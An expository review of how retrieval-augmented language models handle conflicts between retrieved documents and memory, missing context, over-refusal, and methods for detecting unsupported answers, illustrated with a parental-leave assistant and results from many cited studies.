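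These results are correlations. To test for cause, Sun, Zang and colleagues replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random values and, in a separate test, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes affected the probabilities of supported answers much more than the same changes to neighboring heads and layers. These components clearly matter, but a tenfold increase far exceeds anything in normal use, so the test doesn't show that the imbalances in normal use cause errors. In a gentler experiment that comes closer to showing this, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers whenever the two scores indicated a likely error. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

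Later researchers have doubted the scores. *LUMINA* (2025) objects that work of this kind showed a correlation with hallucination without checking that the scores measure the use of context and memory. According to *FACTUM* (2026), the context score also picks up attention to the instructions and the question, which dilutes the signal from the documents. Hu, Li and colleagues used a different method, which divides the credit for each token among the earlier tokens. They found a related pattern, also a correlation, in which unsupported parts of an answer drew more on what the model had just written and less on the documents.

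Shih and colleagues ran a cleaner causal test in their study of confident claims and rumors. They found a direction in the model's vectors that separated the two kinds of prompt, then swapped the values along that direction between matching prompts, leaving everything else unchanged. The swap closed 68% of the gap in behavior in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect. In a further test with facts about countries and states, they could read the claim's authority from the vectors almost perfectly, but changing that information at any single layer hardly affected which source the model followed, so finding information inside a model doesn't show that its answer depends on it.

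### The instruction to use only the documents

Any developer can use a prompt to influence how a model weighs retrieved text against its own memory, though few can change the model's attention heads. The usual grounding instruction tells the model to answer only from the documents and to decline if they don't contain the answer.

Models usually follow an instruction to use only the document when the document states an answer outright. Jeripity Venkata gave five models 100 questions, each with a false document, under two opposite instructions. When told to use only the document, every model followed it at least 91% of the time, even on well-known facts. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 still followed the document on 5 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 6, Llama 4 Maverick on 41 and DeepSeek V3 on 63. The paper's summary gives this range as 6–71%, apparently because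 it leaves out replies that matched neither answer. Switching the instruction had a larger effect than any other change in the study.

More forceful instructions don't reliably help. Sun, Bai and Dredze compared "Try to answer based on" with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" in two small models. With the more forceful wording, Mistral 7B's average score rose from 45.7 to 49.5, but OLMo 2 7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8.

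The second part of the instruction is harder to follow, because the model has to recognize that the answer is missing. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) built three versions of 2,391 questions, with documents that contained the answer, lacked it or contradicted each other. They replaced names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. Sixteen open models had to answer, decline or report the conflict. Most models scored close to the one-third expected from random guessing, with four different grounding prompts.

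The smaller models tended to answer everything. Some of the larger ones made the opposite mistake:

| Model | Answered when it should | Declined when it should | Reported the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66% | 94% | 58% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73% | 66% | 76% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 41% | 97% | 44% |

These are averages over the four prompts for the three models that did best overall in the study. OLMo almost never missed a gap in the documents, but it failed to answer more than half of the questions it could have answered. That is a serious drawback for a company that wants its staff to use the assistant.

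The test may make the prompts look worse than they are. Huq and colleagues searched the replies for set phrases and cut most of them off after 64 tokens, so they could have missed refusals that were worded differently or came later. They also tested none of the leading commercial models. In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, a similar prompt caused few unnecessary refusals.

### Training for faithfulness to the context

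Training could in principle make a model rely on retrieved text over its own memory, which a prompt can't do. Wu and colleagues mention a 2021 proposal to train models on passages with substituted facts. The memorized answer is always wrong on these examples, so the model has to read the passage to answer correctly.

Ordinary training after pretraining has no consistent effect on how much a model relies on retrieved text over its own memory. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, it made Qwen3 models give the memorized answer 13 percentage points less often when the two conflicted, while the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 gave it 21 points more often. A developer who switches to a new model, or to another version of the same one, may get a different balance between documents and memory without warning.

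Training models for RAG has had mixed results. Huq and colleagues tested two models built for it, Self-RAG and ChatQA-1.5, which got 34% and 37% right on the three-way test, again close to chance. Both are based on older Llama models, and neither was designed for this exact task. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), the training method made a large difference. With distracting text in the prompt, Qwen3 4B scored 60.4 on MuSiQue. A better prompt raised this to 61.9, but training on example answers cut it to 28.7. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 58.6 with a basic reward and 63.2 with an additional reward.

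For this small model, the best training beat the best prompt by about a point on MuSiQue, and the worst training did serious damage. Training helped more on some other tasks, including mathematics. Prompting is worth trying first because it is much easier to undo than training. Since several current models already follow a plain statement in a document nearly every time, further training to favor the context would mainly help with passages that need interpretation.

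### Strict and loose faithfulness

A model that always follows retrieved documents will repeat their mistakes, and checking its answers against those documents won't reveal the mistakes. Anyone who can add a document to the knowledge base can also change such a model's answers.

A model with more freedom to depart from the retrieved text can reject a dose that is ten times too high, but it can also fill a gap from memory. If a leave policy doesn't state a number of days, the model might supply the legal minimum for employees, and the reply wouldn't show that the number came from outside the policy.

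Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off with a simple correction. They had GPT-4o answer with and without the document, and kept whichever answer had the higher probability relative to other answers produced the same way. Half of their test cases had a wrong document and a right answer in memory, and the other half had the reverse. With the correction, the model wrongly followed the document in 10.7% of cases, down from 30.4%, but wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5%, up from 2.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. In a real knowledge base, where most documents are right, the same correction could easily lower accuracy.

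Strict faithfulness to retrieved text suits internal policies, since people can correct the documents. In medicine, where models know a lot and an error in a document can injure someone, it would be safer to show both the document's answer and the model's own, and say that they disagree. Models can't yet do this reliably. When Sun, Bai and Dredze gave GPT-5.2 two contradictory passages and asked for every answer the passages supported, it scored about 60 out of 100 if both were plausible and 67 if one was absurd. If the knowledge base held only the outdated leave policy, a model would have no second answer to show.

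## What models do when the retrieved text lacks the answer

When a document states an answer, even a false one, current models usually repeat it. But for the question about contractors in Portugal, the search returns several passages about parental leave, none of which gives the number of days. To measure what models do in such cases, researchers first need a rule for when a set of passages is enough to answer a question.

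### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a context *C* as sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if there is an answer *A′* that is plausible for *Q* given the information in *C*. "Plausible" means that *A′* is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace, even if it isn't true. Reaching *A′* may take several facts, but the context has to state the links between them. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

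Suppose the company gives contractors in Portugal 30 days. All four of these search results are relevant to the question, but only two are sufficient:

| Retrieved text | Sufficient? | Supports the true answer, 30 days? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policies for employees in Portugal and contractors in Spain | No | No |
| An outdated policy that gives contractors in Portugal 20 days | Yes | No |
| Two undated policies for contractors in Portugal, one with 20 days and one with 30 | No | One of them does |
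| The policy for contractors in Spain (30 days) and a note that it also applies in Portugal | Yes | Yes |

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of asking which famous laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and what causes it would rank high in a search, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

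The last column of the table shows entailment, which is whether a context supports a particular answer. A context that entails any answer is sufficient, but it may not entail the correct one, so the outdated policy passes a sufficiency check. Unlike an entailment check, which needs an answer to test, a sufficiency check needs only the question and the passages, so a system can run it before writing anything.

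Joren and colleagues call a context insufficient if it leaves the answer ambiguous. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, a context that says only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient. Most models would answer "France" either way and would probably be right.

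### An automatic rater

Labeling thousands of contexts by hand would take too long, so the researchers looked for a model that could do it. Human experts first labeled 115 questions with their contexts. Many of the insufficient contexts were near misses that mentioned the person or thing in the question. The researchers then compared five automatic methods with the experts' labels:

| Method | Needs the correct answer? | Agreement with experts |
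| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one example | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller model for rating text | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions only | No | 87.0% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% |
| Searching the context for the correct answer | Yes | 80.9% |

Gemini's instructions are to break the question into smaller ones, including any about hidden assumptions, and to answer each before giving a verdict. Given one example, Gemini disagreed with the experts on 8 of the 115 cases. As expected from the definitions, the entailment model's errors were mostly sufficient contexts that it missed. It missed 27% of them, but when it called a context sufficient, it was right 94% of the time.

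Joren and colleagues then ran the best rater on three datasets. In FreshQA, which pairs questions whose answers change over time with web pages chosen by people, 77.4% of the 452 questions had sufficient context. The share was only about 44% for 500 HotpotQA questions, each with five retrieved Wikipedia passages, and 44.6% for 500 MuSiQue questions.

The MuSiQue figure is odd because that dataset comes with supporting passages and the researchers used only its answerable questions. Some contexts may omit a link that the dataset's creators took for granted, and the rater may have misjudged others. None of the 115 expert-labeled cases came from MuSiQue or HotpotQA, so the rater's accuracy on those two datasets could be well below 93%.

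### Abstention with and without passages

Models declined less often once they had passages to work from:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this is desirable, since a model should decline less often when the passages contain the answer. Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of context also makes models more confident, which would lead them to answer when they shouldn't.

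The two columns probably don't cover the same questions. With passages, Claude answered more than half of the questions in each dataset correctly, so it can't have declined 52% of any dataset. The 52% fits the 102 FreshQA questions with insufficient context, of which Claude got 33.3% right. Gemini's 18.6% probably describes the same 102 questions. Without passages, Gemini declined every FreshQA question. If the 18.6% does describe those 102, then with passages it declined 19, got 42 right and got 41 wrong. Under a scoring rule that adds a point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, the passages would have raised its score by one point.

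People often quote a more dramatic result for Gemma 2 27B. According to Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the study, the model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. These percentages also cover different questions. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, the no-context results cover a whole dataset, while the insufficient-context results cover only the questions whose passages failed the rater's check.

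Gemma's 66.1% error rate on questions with insufficient context seems to come from MuSiQue. It can't come from HotpotQA, where Gemma got 37.9% of such questions right, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. It can't come from FreshQA either, because no whole number of its 102 questions comes to 66.1%. In MuSiQue, 277 of the 500 questions had insufficient context. Without passages, Gemma would have given about 51 wrong answers across all 500. Even if all 51 were among the 277, insufficient passages raised the error rate on those questions from at most 18% to 66%.

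### Correct answers from insufficient context

The larger models were often right even when the rater judged the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues summarize the rate as 35–62% of such questions. The detailed results are close to that range:

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
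| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% |

The researchers think parametric memory explains most of this. GPT-4o, for instance, got 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions right with no passages. But even after the researchers removed the questions that models could answer from memory, the models still gave many correct answers, so there must be other reasons.

Some questions are easy to guess, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, or which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the passages contain part of the answer and the model supplies the rest from its training. One question is which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, which the model may have learned in training. Models also guess the intended meaning of ambiguous questions.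 Sometimes the rater is wrong to label the context insufficient.

Few of these explanations would help with a company's private documents. A model might guess that the 30 days in the Spanish policy also apply in Portugal, but its memory can't supply the missing half. The 115 expert-labeled cases are a better guide here, because the questions were harder to answer without the right context. In 52 of them the context was insufficient:

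| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

Four of the five models were right less than 10% of the time, and all five declined to answer at least half of the questions. With 52 questions, each question counts for about two percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little.

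A system that declined to answer whenever the rater found the context insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers about public facts but few about private ones. Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's rating with the model's confidence.

Models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient. In the 63 expert-labeled cases of this kind, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong 3.2% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 14.3% and Gemma 25.4%. Some models failed to combine facts that were all in the context, or got the arithmetic wrong.

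### Six kinds of defect

The developers have since replaced all of these models. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models, including 2025 releases such as Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Those are no longer the newest either, but the test covers far more ways in which a context can fail to support an answer.

The researchers began with questions that the best models could answer from the documents, then introduced a flaw into the question or the text in one of 176 ways. One original question was when the East India Company took control of India. The flawed version shortens the name in the question to "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the text. The model should now decline to answer because the question is ambiguous.

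Each of the 176 methods introduces one of six kinds of defect at one of three levels of severity. A competent model should answer despite the slight flaws at the lowest level and decline at the other two. Four models wrote the damaged versions, and the researchers kept only those that all four approved. That left 1,600 cases with a single document, based on Natural Questions, and 1,506 with several documents. A human expert checked 180 cases from each set and accepted 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document ones.

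The models had to answer or return a code for one of the six defects. This table applies the defects to the parental-leave assistant and gives the average share of cases in which models answered when they should have declined:

| Defect | Parental-leave version | Answered, one document | Answered, several documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | The question is about "the Iberian office", and the company has two | 50% | 32% |
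| Contradiction | One policy gives 20 days and another gives 30 | 12% | 44% |
| Missing information | The policy leaves out the number of days | 12% | 57% |
| False premise | The question asks how large the leave bonus is, and the policy rules out bonuses | 4% | 12% |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average leave worldwide, and the documents cover two offices | 6% | 53% |
| Not a factual question | The question asks whether the policy is fair, and the documents give only its terms | 10% | 33% |

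Models noticed missing information fairly reliably when they had one document, answering anyway in 12% of cases, but with several documents they answered anyway in 57%. The parental-leave assistant is in the second situation, because its search returns up to ten passages. The several-document test has only 161 cases in which models should decline because information is missing, and the human check suggests that roughly one in nine cases in that set is flawed. These problems could account for a few percentage points of the difference, but hardly for most of it.

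Muhamed and colleagues count a refusal as correct only if the model also gives the right reason. By this measure, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with one document, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several, at 47.4%. Both models had helped write and approve the test cases, which may have given them an advantage, although GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro had also done this and scored lower.

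The scores make the single-document results look worse than they would to a user. When the documents had the wrong level of detail, models declined 94% of the time but gave the right reason only 8% of the time. They usually said that information was missing, which is a reasonable answer to someone who asks for a worldwide average when the documents cover two offices, and does much less harm than inventing a number.

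Models also often declined answerable questions, on average 34% of them with one document and 46% with several. GPT-4o was an extreme case in the single-document test, answering only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined but declining more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other (correlation −0.78). So a low rate of unsupported answers doesn't by itself show that a model can tell when the answer is missing.

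Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens to think raised its score by less than one point. The models were also overconfident. When asked to rate their confidence, they chose the highest level for more than 73% of their responses, but only 40–69% of those were correct.

### Declining questions the model could answer

In RefusalBench, over-refusal means declining to answer when the documents contain the answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, studied a different kind, in which irrelevant passages make a model decline a question it could answer from memory.

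The researchers tested open models with about 7 billion weights, using Llama for questions in English and Qwen2.5 for questions in Chinese. To find out what a model knew, they asked it each question repeatedly without documents. They then added passages, some of which supported the correct answer. The "irrelevant" passages, which they picked with a strong search and a reranker, were on a similar subject but did not contain the answer.

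Without passages, Qwen declined none of the questions it should have been able to answer. It declined 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages, and none when one of the ten passages supported the answer. The refusals with irrelevant passages had little to do with what the model knew, since the published rates imply that Qwen also declined about 37% of the questions it could not answer from memory.

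The irrelevant passages caused wrong answers too. Qwen got half of the questions it knew wrong, compared with 22% when it had no passages.

Zhou and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They had the model answer each question 16 times, took the most common answer, and used the share of samples that agreed with it as the model's confidence. The Brier score then compares confidence with correctness:

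Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where *n* is the number of answers, cᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 12 of the 16 samples agree, the confidence is 0.75. A right answer then adds 0.0625 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.5625. Lower scores are better, and a system that is always 50% confident scores 0.25. The researchers left refusals out of the calculation.

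| Passages | English, Llama | Chinese, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 5 supporting, 5 irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| 1 supporting, 19 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.075 |

A single supporting passage made a large difference in both languages, and adding ten irrelevant passages did no visible harm. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can detect whether the needed knowledge is available.

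Part of the improvement is automatic, though. A system that gives every answer the same confidence *p*, where *p* is the share of answers that are right, scores p(1 − p), which is small when nearly all the answers are right. With one supporting passage, 86.3% of Qwen's answers were right, so such a system would score 0.118. Agreement between samples scored lower, at 0.078, so it did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

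With ten irrelevant passages, only 16.8% of the answers Qwen gave were right. Assigning every answer a confidence of 16.8% would score 0.140, much better than the 0.261 from agreement between samples (lower is better). The samples must often have agreed on the same wrong answer, perhaps because they all took it from the same passage that seemed close to answering the question. Agreement would therefore be least reliable for catching unsupported answers when the search has failed.

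### Why the results differ

Joren and colleagues found that passages make models decline less, and Zhou and colleagues found that irrelevant passages make them decline more. One reason is that their models declined at very different rates without passages. In Joren's study, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question without passages, so its rate could only fall. In Zhou's study, Qwen declined just 2.7% of its questions without passages, so its rate could hardly fall. FreshQA also asks about things that change, so a model without current documents has good reason to decline, while Qwen was asked about simple facts and could often answer correctly without passages.

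The prompt and the test material probably matter just as much. GPT-4o declined only 4.8% of the expert-labeled questions with sufficient context, but more than 60% of the answerable questions in the single-document part of RefusalBench. Joren and colleagues used a basic prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. Muhamed and colleagues gave it six codes for declining, and many of their answerable questions contained a slight, deliberately added flaw. Listing six possible defects may well lead a model to treat a harmless flaw as a serious one. Nobody has run both prompts on the same questions, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

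Zhou and colleagues also count it as a mistake when a model declines a question it could answer from memory. With ten irrelevant passages, Qwen declined 36% of all the questions, which is too many by that standard. A closed system should have declined all of them, because the passages didn't contain the answers.

More recent models still make both kinds of error. In the test by Huq and colleagues, OLMo 3.1 32B rarely failed to detect that information was missing, but it did not answer most of the answerable questions. Qwen3.5-Plus gave some wrong answers after Zeng and colleagues removed the supporting passages.

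## Detecting that the needed data is missing

Models often answer even when the retrieved text lacks the answer, so developers add separate checks for missing data. Some checks run before the model writes anything, some while it writes, and some on the finished answer:

| Warning sign | Input | Output | Extra cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search scores | The scores of the retrieved passages | Whether any passage passes a threshold | Almost none | Near misses score well |
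| Sufficiency rater | Question and passages | Sufficient or insufficient | One model call | An outdated document passes |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token in the answer | An average | Almost none | Irrelevant passages can make the model more certain |
| Internal-state probe | A vector inside the model | A probability for each verdict | Little after training, but it needs access to the model's internals | Less accurate on unfamiliar material |
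| Self-rating | Question, passages and answer | A percentage | A few more tokens | Overconfidence |
| Agreement among samples | About ten answers to one question | A measure of how much they differ | About ten times the writing | The same wrong answer every time |
| Claim check | Answer and passages | The share of supported claims | One or more model calls | A supported claim that answers another question |

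### Search scores and sufficiency raters

The software already has the search scores, so checking them takes almost no extra computation. But passages on the right subject can score well even when they don't contain the answer. In the test by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, the scores separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones on the same subject with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of only 0.68. The AUROC here is the probability that a random answerable question scores higher than a random unanswerable one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

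Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, tried to choose the score threshold with a statistical guarantee. They start with questions whose source documents they know and collect the search scores of the right passages. For *n* scores and an allowed error rate of α, they set the threshold so that ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ of the scores pass. With 1,000 right passages and an error rate of 10%, 901 pass. As long as new questions and search results resemble the old ones, a right passage will then pass at least 90% of the time. If no passage passes, this is a sign that the answer may be missing.

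The guarantee doesn't limit how many wrong passages pass, although the paper also states it as if it did. The policies for employees in Portugal and contractors in Spain could both pass. The method also assumes that the search usually finds the right passage. With ten passages per question, at least one passed for 91.1% of Natural Questions items, but for only 75.8% and 61.4% of the questions in two financial datasets, FinQA and TAT-QA, where the search often missed the right passage. Removing the passages below the threshold lowered the share of answers that a judge model accepted from 59.7% to 49.5% on FinQA and from 65.3% to 49.7% on TAT-QA, so the model had needed some of them. On ExpertQA, where the search worked better, the same filter raised the share from 53.0% to 59.5%. A developer can measure in advance how often at least one passage passes, and if that rate is far below 90%, the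 guarantee doesn't hold for that search and those documents.

A second model can read the passages and judge whether they contain enough information to answer the question, instead of relying on scores. The sufficiency rater that Joren and colleagues tested agreed with experts in 93% of cases, but it requires a model call for every question. A much smaller model may not be good enough. Huq and colleagues gave an entailment model their three-way test (answer, decline or report a conflict). Without training on the task, it got 36.9% right, compared with 33% for guessing.

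### Token probabilities

A model's token probabilities can show how uncertain it is. For an answer with tokens r₁, …, r_N and a prompt *x*, a simple measure of uncertainty is

u = −(1/N) Σ ln P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁, x).

Dividing by *N* keeps long answers from looking uncertain just because they are long. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.31, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 1.20. The calculation reuses probabilities the model has already produced, though some commercial services don't share them.

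Low probabilities can also reflect a choice between wordings. "Thirty days" and "one month off" might split the probability between them without any doubt about the policy. A more serious problem for grounded systems is that adding passages changes the probabilities, whether or not the passages help. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured this on 3,000 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. They sampled ten answers per question and computed several measures of uncertainty, where lower means more certain:

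| Model and measure | No document | Irrelevant document | Right document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, from token probabilities | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B, from token probabilities | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B, from disagreement among samples | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

For Mistral, an irrelevant document reduced disagreement almost as much as the right one did. Some of that agreement may be harmless, since ten replies would also agree if they all said the document doesn't contain the answer. But when Llama gave the same answer with and without the irrelevant document, most measures of disagreement rose slightly, so the overall fall must come from questions where the document changed the answer.

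Irrelevant text doesn't always have this effect. *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that a search had returned, and both accuracy and certainty fell on two of three datasets. A developer can't rely on either result, so token probabilities are weak evidence that the needed data is missing.

### Probes of the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that reads the vectors inside a model. Huq and colleagues trained one for their three-way test. The model processes the whole prompt, and the probe takes the vector *h* at the last token of the prompt in one layer. For each verdict *c*, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* and turns the three sums into probabilities:

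P(c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ exp(w_j · h + b_j).

Training on labeled examples sets the weights w_c and the constants b_c. The researchers tried every layer and kept the best one, which was usually near the middle of the model. Since the probe runs before the model writes its first word, the system can still stop it from answering.

Across 16 models, the probes were right 69–91% of the time. This table compares them with the average of four grounding prompts for the three models that followed those prompts best:

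| Model | Right, prompts | Right, probe | False answers, prompts | False answers, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73% | 82% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 88% | 28% | 8% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 61% | 90% | 19% | 6% |

A false answer is one the model gives when it should have declined or reported a conflict. The probe also helped with over-refusal. For OLMo, it identified 86% of the answerable questions, whereas the model had answered only 41% of them under the prompts. The probe's advantage over the best single prompt was sometimes smaller, and it had none for gpt-oss-20b.

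When Huq and colleagues shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to 33%, so the probes had found real information about the documents. The vector also affects the model's reply, which often changed substantially when the researchers swapped in the vector from a different kind of case. Apparently many models represent the gap in the documents but answer anyway, much like the reasoning models that detect an unsolvable problem and still try to solve it.

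A probe needs access to the model's vectors, which rules out most commercial models. Changing the model may mean training a new probe, since probes transferred well between the later training stages of OLMo 2 but not to or from the version that had only been pretrained. Accuracy also fell when the question came before the documents. Probes trained on prompts with five documents did worse on prompts with twenty, falling from 86% to 81% for Qwen3 4B and from 84% to 68% for Llama 3.2 3B. The documents in the "missing" cases came from other questions in the dataset. Near misses in a company's documents, such as two leave policies that differ in one word, are probably harder to recognize.

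Other detectors use the model's attention as it generates an answer. Geissler and colleagues calculated how much attention went to each passage when the model generated each token, relative to the context and the answer so far, and trained a classifier on the results. At best, the classifier detected 77% of the answers that were inconsistent with the documents.

### The model's rating of its own answer

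The cheapest check on a finished answer is to ask the model how confident it is. To find out whether such ratings mean anything, researchers often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which half are right, and 40 answers with 65% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 0.45 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.31.

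In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured self-rated confidence in four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using three retrieved passages per question. The average ECE over four datasets was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. The ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an average AUROC between 0.55 and 0.68. The models in RefusalBench were overconfident too.

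In another test, the researchers always included the right passage and added two others. Unhelpful passages, including completely irrelevant ones, raised the models' stated confidence. Passages that supported a wrong answer left confidence almost unchanged, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about a third. More text seems to make these models more confident, regardless of its relevance.

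Liu and colleagues improved the ratings by training on about 2,000 examples, which reduced the ECE by 10.9% on data like the training set and 8.0% on other data. One of their rules is that a model should answer from memory when no passage helps, which would be wrong for a closed system such as the parental-leave assistant.

### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

A model that lacks a fact may make up a different answer each time it is asked. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, call such answers confabulations. One common method for detecting them, SelfCheckGPT, asks the model the same question repeatedly. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method splits one main answer into sentences and compares each sentence with several other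 answers that the model generated with some randomness. A sentence that the other answers contradict is suspect.

Semantic entropy compares whole answers by meaning. An entailment model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "30 days" and "thirty days of leave" count as one answer. If p_j is the share of samples in group *j*, then

H = −Σ p_j ln p_j.

(Some versions weight each sample by its token probability instead of counting samples equally.) Here are two invented sets of ten answers to the question about contractors in Portugal, for whom no policy exists:

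| Answer | Scattered answers | Identical answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 4 | 10 |
| 140 days | 3 | 0 |
| 20 days | 2 | 0 |
| 120 days | 1 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.28 | 0 |

For the scattered answers, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28. The highest possible value for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30, so 1.28 would be a fairly clear warning. For the identical answers, the entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0. Ten identical correct answers would also score 0, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Identical errors are a particular risk in a grounded system, where every sample might copy the 30 days from the same Spanish policy.

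Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder such errors are to catch. They called an error self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. They then tested detectors on science and trivia questions, without documents, using four models with 7 to 14 billion weights:

| Detector | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
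| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Internal-state probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The semantic entropy result follows almost directly from the definition, because all the samples agree on these errors, while some correct answers vary. The other rows are more informative, and the probe clearly did best. Tan and colleagues also found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, up to about 70 billion weights, but self-consistent errors stayed level or became slightly more common, so checking for agreement would miss a growing share of the remaining errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a separate test in which about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations were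 identical in all ten samples.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe of a second model's vectors raised the average AUROC on these errors from 0.81 to 0.86. The benefit might be smaller in a grounded system, where both models would read the same misleading passages.

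Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples on average, but it still requires several answers per question. Li and Du point out that grouping the answers can go wrong too, because the usual method depends on the order in which it compares them and on the entailment model's mistakes. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that high entropy doesn't identify its own cause. A developer therefore can't tell from the entropy alone whether a document is missing.

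Combining signs works better than relying on semantic entropy alone. On the questions used in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.595, while a classifier with 31 features, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825.

### Checking claims and citations

Unlike agreement among samples, a claim check compares the answer with the retrieved passages. Software splits the answer into claims, and an entailment model or a general language model checks whether the passages support each one. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total. A citation check does the same but compares each claim only with the passage the answer cites for it. Some models are trained for this work, such as MiniCheck, which checks claims, and LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported tokens. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns against comparing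 these models' published scores, because their training data, test settings and metrics differ.

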